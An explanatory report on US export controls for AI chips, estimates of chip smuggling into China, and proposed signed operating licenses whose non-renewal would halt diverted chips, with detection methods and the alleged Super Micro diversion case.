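# Revoking AI chip licenses after a detected export diversion

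## AI chips, export licenses and operating licenses

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic behind large neural networks, which is mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing units (GPUs) that draw images in video games. The best-known are the A100, H100, H200 and newer B200 from the US company Nvidia. Training a leading AI model, or running one for millions of customers, takes thousands of these chips wired together in a data center.

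The United States restricts where AI chips may go. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations' main legal basis, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. BIS first controlled advanced AI chips as a class under the EAR in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

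BIS gave its reasons most recently in a November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help a foreign military or intelligence service, for example to develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence", but the chips are the same. The strictest controls apply to countries under US arms embargo, listed in the EAR as Country Group D:5. The group includes China, Russia and Iran, and the rules for AI chips treat Macau the same way.

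### Two meanings of "license"

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a stated destination and end user, the person or organization that receives and uses the chip. The US bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) notes, but Nvidia's H200 is a step below those. In January 2026, BIS opened the H200 and comparable chips to licensed export to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) examines the change.

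Such a license comes with conditions. Under the rule in the Federal Register, total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, and the company receiving the chips must screen its own remote users. These conditions bind only people and companies, so if the buyer breaks them and resells an H200, BIS can pursue those responsible, but the chip still computes as fast as before.

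An operating license is a signed digital file that lets one particular chip run for a limited time or amount of work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a sample license that allows a single chip 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal timer), which is roughly a week of continuous running on an H100. The chip checks the signature, counts down its allowance and halts at zero unless it has another valid license. The license issuer is the body that signs these files and can decline to sign the next one.

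An export license therefore governs a shipment, while an operating license would govern the chip for as long as it works. Under the proposals, the license issuer could refuse to renew a chip's operating license because of a breach of the export rules, and the chip would stop working when its current license ran out.

### What counts as diversion

Diversion is the movement or transfer of a chip to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not allow. The authorization need not be an export license. Many chips leave the United States without a license because the rules do not require one for that buyer in that country. These chips can still be diverted later, because the EAR also cover reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (a change of end user or end use within one foreign country).

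The familiar kind of diversion is onward shipment. For example, a dealer in Southeast Asia orders servers for a local data center, then sends them on to China. Because the chips move, anyone who can locate them has a chance of noticing the diversion.

Chips can also be diverted without being moved. Suppose a data center operator in Malaysia buys H100s lawfully and later sells them, in place, to the local subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shenzhen. That sale needs a US license. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated a November 2023 requirement that advanced AI chips need a license if they are going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company receiving them is somewhere else. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that exporters had begun to doubt that the requirement survived,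 because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of it to a different section of the EAR and BIS had then announced that it would not enforce that rule. This kind of sale is a problem for an operating license scheme because a check of the chips' location would not detect it.

### Remote use

Renting chips is harder to classify. A company in Shanghai can log in to a data center in Malaysia and train a model there without owning or receiving a chip. For years the controls did not cover this. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2018 statute does not explicitly mention remote access, and Senator McCormick's office (2025) cited that gap in support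 of a bill to extend the controls to it. The House passed such a bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

BIS went ahead without it. Since November 19, 2026, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule controls the chips rather than remote access to them, presumably because the existing statute covers transfers of items. A data center that bought its chips lawfully also needs a license if it later takes on such customers.

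Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers linked to work as one count together toward the threshold.

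Remote use of a lawfully placed chip can now amount to diversion, but often it does not. Renting 100 H100s to a Chinese start-up, for example, stays below the threshold. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick the products or posts a user sees. Data centers that were already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. An individual export license can be stricter than the general rule, as the H200 conditions on remote users show.

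Some of this may change, because the rule is interim and open for public comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster also considers several of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable. A license issuer acting on remote use would be relying on law that is a few weeks old.

### How many chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

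The H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different kinds of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. For example, 400 of the older A100s count as 126 H100-equivalents, and a single B200 counts as more than two. Epoch's median is lower in physical chips, at about 466,000. The physical count is more useful for operating licenses because each chip would need its own license.

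The researchers estimated the flow of smuggled chips into China in two ways, one based on exports and the other on the Chinese market. For the first, they compiled every publicly alleged case of diverted or missing chips from indictments and press investigations, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the likely number of gray-market sellers by the likely volume each one handled, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. They ran a computer simulation that drew each uncertain input at random many times. The median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the export-based estimate and about 700,000 for the market-based one. The published range combines the two estimates.

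Epoch's estimate of how many chips were smuggled depends almost entirely on a guess about the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch used a median of 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. If the true share is near 80%, most of the smuggled chips already appear in an indictment or investigation. Smuggling may have supplied more of China's AI computing power than lawful imports and domestic production combined if the share is closer to 10%.

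Other evidence points to the same order of magnitude. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's median for that year is 169,000, but Epoch modeled its Chinese-side estimate on the CNAS work, so the two figures are not fully independent. Customs records are a better check. According to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone.

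These figures cover only hardware that physically entered China. They exclude chips that stayed in a third country and passed to an unauthorized owner there, so total diversion is probably larger.

### The operating license proposal

Petrie credits the proposal, which dates from 2024, to Onni Aarne and colleagues, who wrote for CNAS, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. Petrie and later writers call it "offline licensing" because a chip can check a license file without a live connection. The version in CNAS (2024) relies on a dedicated security module, a protected part of the chip that lets it function only with a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. One listed use is against owners found to have acquired a chip in violation of an export control agreement. Petrie then worked out a minimal design that a chipmaker could deliver as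 an update to firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Under that design, a smuggled chip soon needs a new license, and its holder must lie to the regulator or the chip will stop working. Petrie also notes, in a single sentence, that the regulator can stop issuing licenses for chips that an inspector finds missing.

False paperwork might keep a diverted chip running, at least for a while. An operating license does not detect diversion, so the chip keeps running for as long as the license issuer believes the paperwork. The issuer could revoke the license after learning of the diversion, but someone would first have to discover it.

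Parts of this system already exist. BIS issues export licenses under the EAR. According to Nvidia documentation cited by Petrie, the H100 will not start with altered or outdated firmware, and an operating-license scheme would depend on that protection. CNAS reports that some companies already use similar hardware licenses for commercial purposes.

Operating licenses for export enforcement are still proposals. No government appears to issue them, and US export rules do not require a chip to have one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing as a future option. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a rebuilding.tech policy proposal addressed to BIS, lists it among possible enforcement tools and warns that some of them may take years of research to build securely. Petrie was more hopeful in 2024 and thought a firmware version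 could reach existing chips within twelve months.

Congress has not filled the gap. The text of the Chip Security Act quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would require a way to verify whether an exported chip has been diverted, but not a way to stop it. The act remains a bill. On December 3, 2026, lawmakers were still trying to add a package of chip measures to the year-end defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

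## How refusing renewal stops a chip, and how long it takes

### The license and the meter

The operating license in Petrie's 2024 design is a small signed file with three pieces of data. The device ID identifies the one chip that may use the license. The license ID is a serial number that increases with each new license. The allowance is the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The license issuer signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the issuer holds, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key is stored in the firmware, which the chipmaker signs, so the chip would no longer start if its owner swapped in a different key.

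A chip under this design goes through four steps:

1. At start-up, the chip confirms that its firmware is genuine and not an outdated version.
2. It searches its permanent memory for a license with its own device ID, a license ID higher than any it has used before, a sensible allowance (not a negative number, for example) and a valid signature.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the license ID as used and adds the allowance to its meter. If it finds none, it displays an error message and does no computing.
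4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The device ID stops an owner from running thousands of chips on one license, and the rising license ID stops anyone from using a license twice.

A meter could track other things, such as energy or data moving to and from memory. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow running time, which is easy to write rules about. The sample license allows an H100 to run for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second. An owner who switches the chip off loses whatever remains of the current license.

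Renewal can be mostly automatic. The owner sends the regulator a list of device IDs by email or through a web portal. The regulator checks that the owner is allowed to use those chips and signs new licenses, which the chipmaker could distribute from its existing servers.

Petrie's design has no separate procedure for revocation. When chips turn out to be missing, the regulator "could cease providing licenses for those chips", which in practice means leaving their device IDs out of the next batch of licenses. The missing chips use up the licenses they already have, then stop at step 2.

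### Why not send a shutdown command?

A shutdown command works only if the chip receives it, and someone holding smuggled chips can disconnect them from the internet. For this reason, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that a chip needs a "deadman's switch", which cuts out unless someone keeps renewing permission, like the pedal that a train driver must hold down. An owner who blocks licenses from reaching such a chip only makes it stop sooner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls refusal of renewal "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip.

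The drawback is that mistakes and breakdowns stop lawful chips too, because a chip halts if its new license doesn't arrive. A lost shutdown command, by contrast, would leave a diverted chip running. Petrie recommends licenses that last at least several days, which gives time to repair a broken connection or deliver licenses another way, such as by satellite or on a storage device carried to the site. Losing the signing keys is a bigger worry. If every copy were destroyed, no one could renew any license and all the chips would stop permanently, so the issuer would need backups in several places.

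Nvidia opposes remote disabling of any kind. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Some of the company's criticism concerns secret controls, but an operating license need not be secret, because the owner installs it and can see when it will expire. Nvidia also objects to single points of failure, and that objection does apply to licenses, since every chip would depend on the issuer's keys. Petrie's later paper suggests requiring several parties to sign each license and using different keys for different batches of chips. Requiring more signatures makes a stolen key less useful, but one absent signer could then hold up everyone's renewals.

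A chip can sometimes detect a violation and stop by itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that restrict themselves when they cannot confirm that they are in a permitted place. It treats operating licenses separately, as a way to respond to conduct that a chip cannot detect, such as a sale that leaves the chips where they are. Responding to such a sale takes time because someone has to learn of it and decide what to do.

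Instead of stopping diverted chips completely, a chipmaker could end their software updates, technical support and warranty. The chips would keep computing with the software they already have, but their holder would face unpatched bugs and get no replacements for broken parts. A license scheme could also just slow the chips down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND version in which an expired license cuts a chip to 1% of its performance. At that rate, 2,000 chips do the work of 20, which is useless for training a large model but might let an owner copy data off the machines.

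Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The software could reveal a diversion, but Nvidia's current measures do not disable chips.

### How long the chips keep running

Petrie does not calculate how long diverted chips would keep working after the diversion is detected, but the delay depends mainly on T, the length of a license in days, and D, the number of days between detection and the decision to refuse renewal.

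Suppose that the chips run constantly and that their licenses expire evenly over time. With 90-day licenses, about one chip in 90 then needs a new license on any given day. Until the decision, the issuer renews licenses as usual and every chip keeps running. On the day of the decision, some chips have only just renewed and have nearly T days left, while others are about to run out. The average is T/2. Counting from detection, then:

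- average running time = D + T/2
- longest running time = D + T

If 2,000 diverted chips have 90-day licenses and the decision to refuse renewal takes 30 days, the chips run for another 30 + 45 = 75 days on average, and the last one stops on day 120. Together they do 150,000 chip-days of work, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day.

If the chips are H100s, 150,000 chip-days come to about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An H100 can perform just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and this estimate assumes the chips average 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for training. The total is about half the 10<sup>25</sup> operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, as Ansari notes.

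The issuer can shorten the delay with a hold, where it stops renewing licenses on the day of detection and deliberates afterward. If it later confirms the refusal, the 30 days of deliberation add nothing to the delay. The chips run for 45 more days on average and 90 at most, for a total of 90,000 chip-days. About 670 of the 2,000 chips would stop before the 30 days were up, and if the suspicion proved wrong, the hold would have stopped them wrongly.

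The same arithmetic gives the delay for other license lengths:

| License length | Average delay, decision after 30 days | Last chip stops | Average delay, hold from detection | Last chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30.5 days | day 31 | 0.5 days | day 1 |
| 7 days | 33.5 days | day 37 | 3.5 days | day 7 |
| 30 days | 45 days | day 60 | 15 days | day 30 |
| 90 days | 75 days | day 120 | 45 days | day 90 |
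| 365 days | 212.5 days | day 395 | 182.5 days | day 365 |

Shortening licenses from 90 days to 7 cuts the average delay from 75 days to 33.5, but going from 7 days to 1 saves only three more. By then almost all of the delay is time spent on the decision, so an issuer that wants to act faster has to decide faster or use a hold. Daily licenses would also leave lawful owners very little time to deal with a network failure. Weekly licenses look like a reasonable compromise on these numbers, although *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* leaves the right size open.

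Existing chips may not be able to handle weekly licenses. Petrie's 2024 design securely records used licenses with eFuses, which a chip can blow but never restore. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each license uses up one fuse, a chip with 20 spare fuses and a five-year working life needs licenses that last about 90 days. Weekly licenses would take about 260 fuses, and daily ones more than 1,800. Restarts use up fuses faster, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its license and must start another.

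Some of the formula's assumptions may not hold. If a data center switched on all its chips on the same day, their licenses might all expire together. Depending on the date of the decision, all 2,000 could stop the next day or run for almost another 90 days. The issuer could prevent this by varying the length of the first licenses. Petrie's meter also counts clock cycles instead of days, so a chip that often idles at a slower clock speed could last beyond day 120, though it still could not do more computing than its allowance permits.

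The formula also measures the delay from detection. If an unauthorized user had the chips for eight months before anyone noticed, those eight months add to the delay, and changing the license length would not shorten them.

### Stored licenses

An owner with spare licenses could keep a chip running for much longer than an owner with only the license in use, because the issuer cannot take back a license it has already signed. In Petrie's 2024 design, the license has no expiry date, only an allowance, so a spare would still work years later.

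Each spare license adds a full term, T, to the delay. If all 2,000 chips in the example had one unused 90-day license in memory, the average delay would rise from 75 days to 165, and the work done would rise from 150,000 chip-days to 330,000. A hold would still shorten the delay by 30 days, but it would not affect the spares.

Petrie would ideally have chips store several licenses so that lawful users avoid needless interruptions. But owners could also stockpile licenses in case the regulator later stops issuing them. To make this harder, Petrie suggests that regulators require attestation before they issue more. The chip would report which licenses it has used and sign the report with a key held inside it. The regulator could compare the report with its own records to see how many licenses remain unused. Today's chips may not include this information in their attestation reports, so chipmakers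 might have to add it.

Even with attestation, the issuer must decide how early to send the next license. If it sends the license as soon as the chip starts the current one, every chip always has a spare. If it waits until the last week, about 7 in every 90 chips have a spare at any moment, and the average delay grows from 75 days to 82. Each day early adds one day to both the average and the longest delay, so a week's margin for technical trouble adds fairly little delay.

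Petrie's 2025 design makes licenses harder to stockpile. The chip generates a random number, called a nonce, and the issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number, so an owner cannot collect licenses for numbers the chip has not yet generated. But each valid license adds to the chip's allowance, so the issuer would still need to limit how much allowance a chip can build up while it stays on.

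The allowance in this version also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. To ship a server to another country, someone has to unplug it, and it then needs a fresh license before it can work again. If the issuer already knows about the diversion, the delay for that chip is zero. Chips that change hands without leaving their racks can stay on, so the ordinary formula still applies to them.

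### Chips that a refusal would not stop

Refusing renewal does nothing to a chip that runs without a license, including the AI chips already in use. The chips that smugglers have already brought into China would keep working. Petrie's firmware update could add the license check to them, but someone with smuggled chips has no reason to install it.

Lawful owners might install the firmware update. Governments could require it where they have the authority. Where they don't, Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty, or of the favorable treatment that some buyers receive from BIS when they apply for more chips. Attestation could then confirm that the chips have the new firmware and can no longer go back to the old version. The update would not recover chips that smugglers already have, but it could cover chips now in lawful hands that are diverted later.

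Physical tampering is the other main weakness. Petrie acknowledges that a firmware version would be vulnerable to hardware attacks, though these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. CNAS suggested in 2024 that early firmware licenses could still be a useful extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. The next step would be chips that show lasting signs of tampering, which inspectors could check for on occasional visits.

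Petrie's 2025 design is intended to provide much stronger protection by placing thousands of small circuits throughout the chip. Each circuit checks for a license separately and blocks some essential operation without one. Even 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of a chip the size of an H100. The stated goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so the diversion of 2,000 chips in the example is smaller than those the design mainly addresses.

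Chipmakers would have to design this protection into new chips. Ansari rates both hardware off-switches and remote disabling as still needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough, and Ansari allows about four more years for the new chips to become widespread.

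## How diverted chips are found and identified

To refuse renewal, a license issuer needs the device IDs of the diverted chips. Investigators seldom have these IDs at first. A tip or a customs record might lead them to suspect a company, and an inspector might then find that some of its servers are missing, but someone still has to work out which chips those servers held.

### Inspections and inventories

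An on-site inspection is the most direct way to check that a chip is where it should be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a procedure in which the data center first hands over its export license, a map of its racks and an inventory with serial numbers. Inspectors then visit, check a random sample of chips against the inventory and photograph what they find. The inspectors would come from BIS or an accredited auditing firm, though BIS does not yet accredit such firms.

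A random sample can reveal that chips are missing without identifying most of them. Suppose 200 of a data center's 2,000 chips are gone. If inspectors pick 30 serial numbers at random from the inventory and ask to see each chip, they have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>) of discovering that at least one is missing. But they would expect to find only about three missing chips. The issuer could list those three and would need a full inventory to identify the other 197. If only 20 chips are gone, a sample of 30 would miss the diversion about three times in four.

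Inspectors also need a reliable inventory list to check against. BIS knows the quantities and end users named in license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show past shipments, not what a site holds now. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centers that BIS has approved in advance under its Data Center Validated End User program must keep logs and report twice a year. Without a list, an inspector can still notice a gross mismatch, such as a building too small for the number of chips its owner bought.

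Visits take a lot of staff time, and BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad as of 2024. These officers check every kind of controlled product. Avellar and Grunewald suggest methods that need less staff time, such as a live video tour in which an auditor tells the data center's staff where to walk and which rack to open. The staff can't use a prepared recording because they don't know the instructions in advance, but AI video generated in real time might still fool the auditor.

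BIS could also pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time. A missed deadline is weaker evidence of diversion than an empty rack, because a shipping mistake could also cause it.

Inspecting declared sites will not find chips held at undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

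### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a US server maker, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and senior executive; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment. A Southeast Asian company, identified as Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they continued to China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

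Super Micro's compliance staff had looked into Company-1 as its orders grew. They put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

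Super Micro carried out a stricter audit in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* that Sun said the job would need about 100 people, plus forklift operators and a shuttle bus. KEYT reported allegations that one auditor was off site, enjoying entertainment paid for by Company-1, and that Sun sent the auditor photos and videos of the replicas.

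Sun then texted Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. The inspection of 2,107 servers was therefore the company's own August 2025 audit, not a government inspection.

Before a BIS officer visited in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded the two brokers. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

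Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

If the allegations are true, counting boxes and reading stickers would not have exposed the scheme. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the inspectors' hosts against a list of names submitted in advance, looking for tampered labels and testing whether the equipment works. Attestation would be a stronger test, because a replica has no secret key and so could not sign an inspector's challenge. To test servers stored in a warehouse, inspectors would have to unpack a sample and supply enough power to switch the chips on.

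### Location verification

Attestation shows which chip is answering, and the time it takes to answer limits how far away it can be. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after 5 milliseconds:

- longest possible round trip = 200 × 5 = 1,000 km
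- longest possible distance = 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 km

A 500 km circle around a landmark in Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur but not Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A signal through fiber would need at least 26 milliseconds to travel to Shenzhen and back, so a chip that responds in 5 milliseconds cannot be there.

A slow answer leaves more doubt. If the chip takes 40 milliseconds to answer, it could be up to 4,000 km away, possibly in Shenzhen, or it could still be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network or an indirect cable route. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted area, but it can rarely prove that the chip is in a forbidden one. Proof would need a fast answer to a landmark near the forbidden site, and whoever holds the chip can delay the answer or disconnect the chip.

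Using several landmarks gives a smaller area, since the chip must lie inside every circle. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the method on a cloud machine, with usable measurements from 30 landmarks. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and a circle of that size around Singapore would include Shenzhen. The test accepted the machine's true location and rejected 9 of 11 false ones around the world.

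Landmarks closer to the data center would give tighter limits on a chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of them near places with a high risk of diversion, at an estimated cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expects the method to identify only the country in most cases. Even that could be difficult near a border. Hanoi, for example, is roughly 150 km from China, which adds only 1.5 milliseconds to the round trip.

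Network trouble can make a lawful chip look suspicious, and so can a deliberate delay in its answers, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests as a way to keep the chip's exact location private. A landmark's registered location can also be wrong. In the cloud test, one of 169 landmarks reported an answer in under a millisecond, which was impossible over the distance implied by its registered location.

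Other errors make a diverted chip appear to be where it should be. An attacker might take control of a landmark and fake the timings. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have a computer in Malaysia answer on behalf of a chip in China. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that unusually fast private lines can make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This would fool a verifier that estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds. The safest calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which increases the circle's radius in the 5-millisecond example from 500 km to 750 km.

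Chips that are switched off cannot respond to location checks, so location verification would not have tracked the Super Micro servers through the warehouses and shipping routes where they allegedly disappeared. It might have raised suspicion later, when none of Company-1's chips came online in Southeast Asia.

Nvidia announced optional location software for data center owners in December 2025. It uses communication delays with Nvidia's servers to estimate where a chip is. The system, Fleet Intelligence, now covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

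Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud providers, announced on November 30, 2026, applies to "neoclouds", newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The Fleet Intelligence software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), and Nvidia will also carry out physical checks on site (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The requirement should help reveal future diversions from these companies, but it will do little about the chips already smuggled into China, whose holders are unlikely to install the software. By Epoch's median estimate, those chips outnumber the ones Fleet Intelligence covers by more than four to one.

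### Missing and odd renewal requests

Operating licenses would create evidence that BIS lacks today, because every working chip would need its license renewed regularly. Nobody has measured how reliable this evidence would be, but Petrie's design suggests what an issuer could look for.

One sign of diversion is that a chip stops requesting licenses. The chip might have been stolen, but it might also be broken, in storage or waiting for repair. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data center with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year. If 200 of its chips stopped requesting licenses in one month, ordinary failures would be an unlikely explanation, although the owner might be upgrading the site.

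A diverted chip whose license requests look normal is a greater danger than one that stops sending requests, because that chip will stop working once it has used up its licenses.

Early license requests could also be a sign that chips have been moved. A power loss erases the current license, so a chip that requests a new weekly license after two days has probably restarted. If 500 chips all send requests early, the data center may have had a power cut, or someone may have unplugged the chips and moved them. The issuer could ask the owner which happened and request a location check.

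The most useful license requests might be those that contradict another record. If Company-1's chips had needed operating licenses, the company would have had to request licenses to keep them running in China while telling auditors that the same chips were boxed up in a warehouse. It could have claimed instead that the chips were running in a local data center, but an inspector could then have asked to see it.

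### Customs, sales and ownership records

Investigators usually use documents to identify a suspicious company or route before they identify any chips. An auditor can compare a shipment's invoice, export filing, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipt to find quantities or destinations that do not match. This becomes harder as the chips change hands. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers, and a few large distributors supply many more small resellers around the world.

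Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind other companies. They think the checks would work mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a US prosecution in Tampa in which the supposed buyer of the GPUs was Janford Realtor, a company that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a property deal. A simple check of its business might have raised suspicion. In a Los Angeles case, the shipments were labeled for Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that did not require a license at the time, and their papers appeared valid when they left the United States.

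On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department said that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. License applications name the end user, so BIS will soon have more records to compare and inspectors will have a starting point.

The gap of more than $3 billion between Malaysian and Chinese trade records of server shipments points to a smuggling route, but it does not identify a seller or a chip. Part of such a gap can also come from countries recording the same goods differently.

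Ownership records matter most when chips are sold without being moved, since location checks cannot detect such a sale. Corporate filings might reveal the buyer's parent company, and specialized software can search them for hidden links. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters use this software before a sale, but caution that such a check does not monitor the buyer afterward. A license issuer could repeat the check at intervals before renewing licenses, though a front company whose filings show no suspicious links would still pass.

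### Whistleblowers

An employee of a smuggling company may know things that no outside check would reveal, such as the real delivery address or the plan for fooling an auditor. A shipping clerk might have the chips' serial numbers. But an informant can be mistaken, hold a grudge or know about only one part of a deal, so investigators would need to compare what the informant says with other records.

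The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay and protect whistleblowers. An informant whose original information led to a successful BIS case would receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The bill is modeled on a program at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. IAPS's *Issue Brief* credits that program with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade.

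The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved a House version in April (CongressDocket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025), but the legislation was still pending in the House in June.

The whistleblower's reward would depend on BIS collecting a penalty. If a tip allowed an issuer to stop 2,000 chips but BIS never collected from a smuggler abroad, the whistleblower would apparently get nothing. A license scheme that relied on whistleblowers might need a separate reward for information that identifies diverted chips.

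### Seized goods and outside investigators

A seized chip gives the clearest evidence of identity. Officials can switch it on and use attestation to confirm its device ID, even if its label is wrong. They don't need to revoke the license of a chip they already hold, but it may help them find others from the same order. However, one smuggled server does not prove that the buyer diverted the rest.

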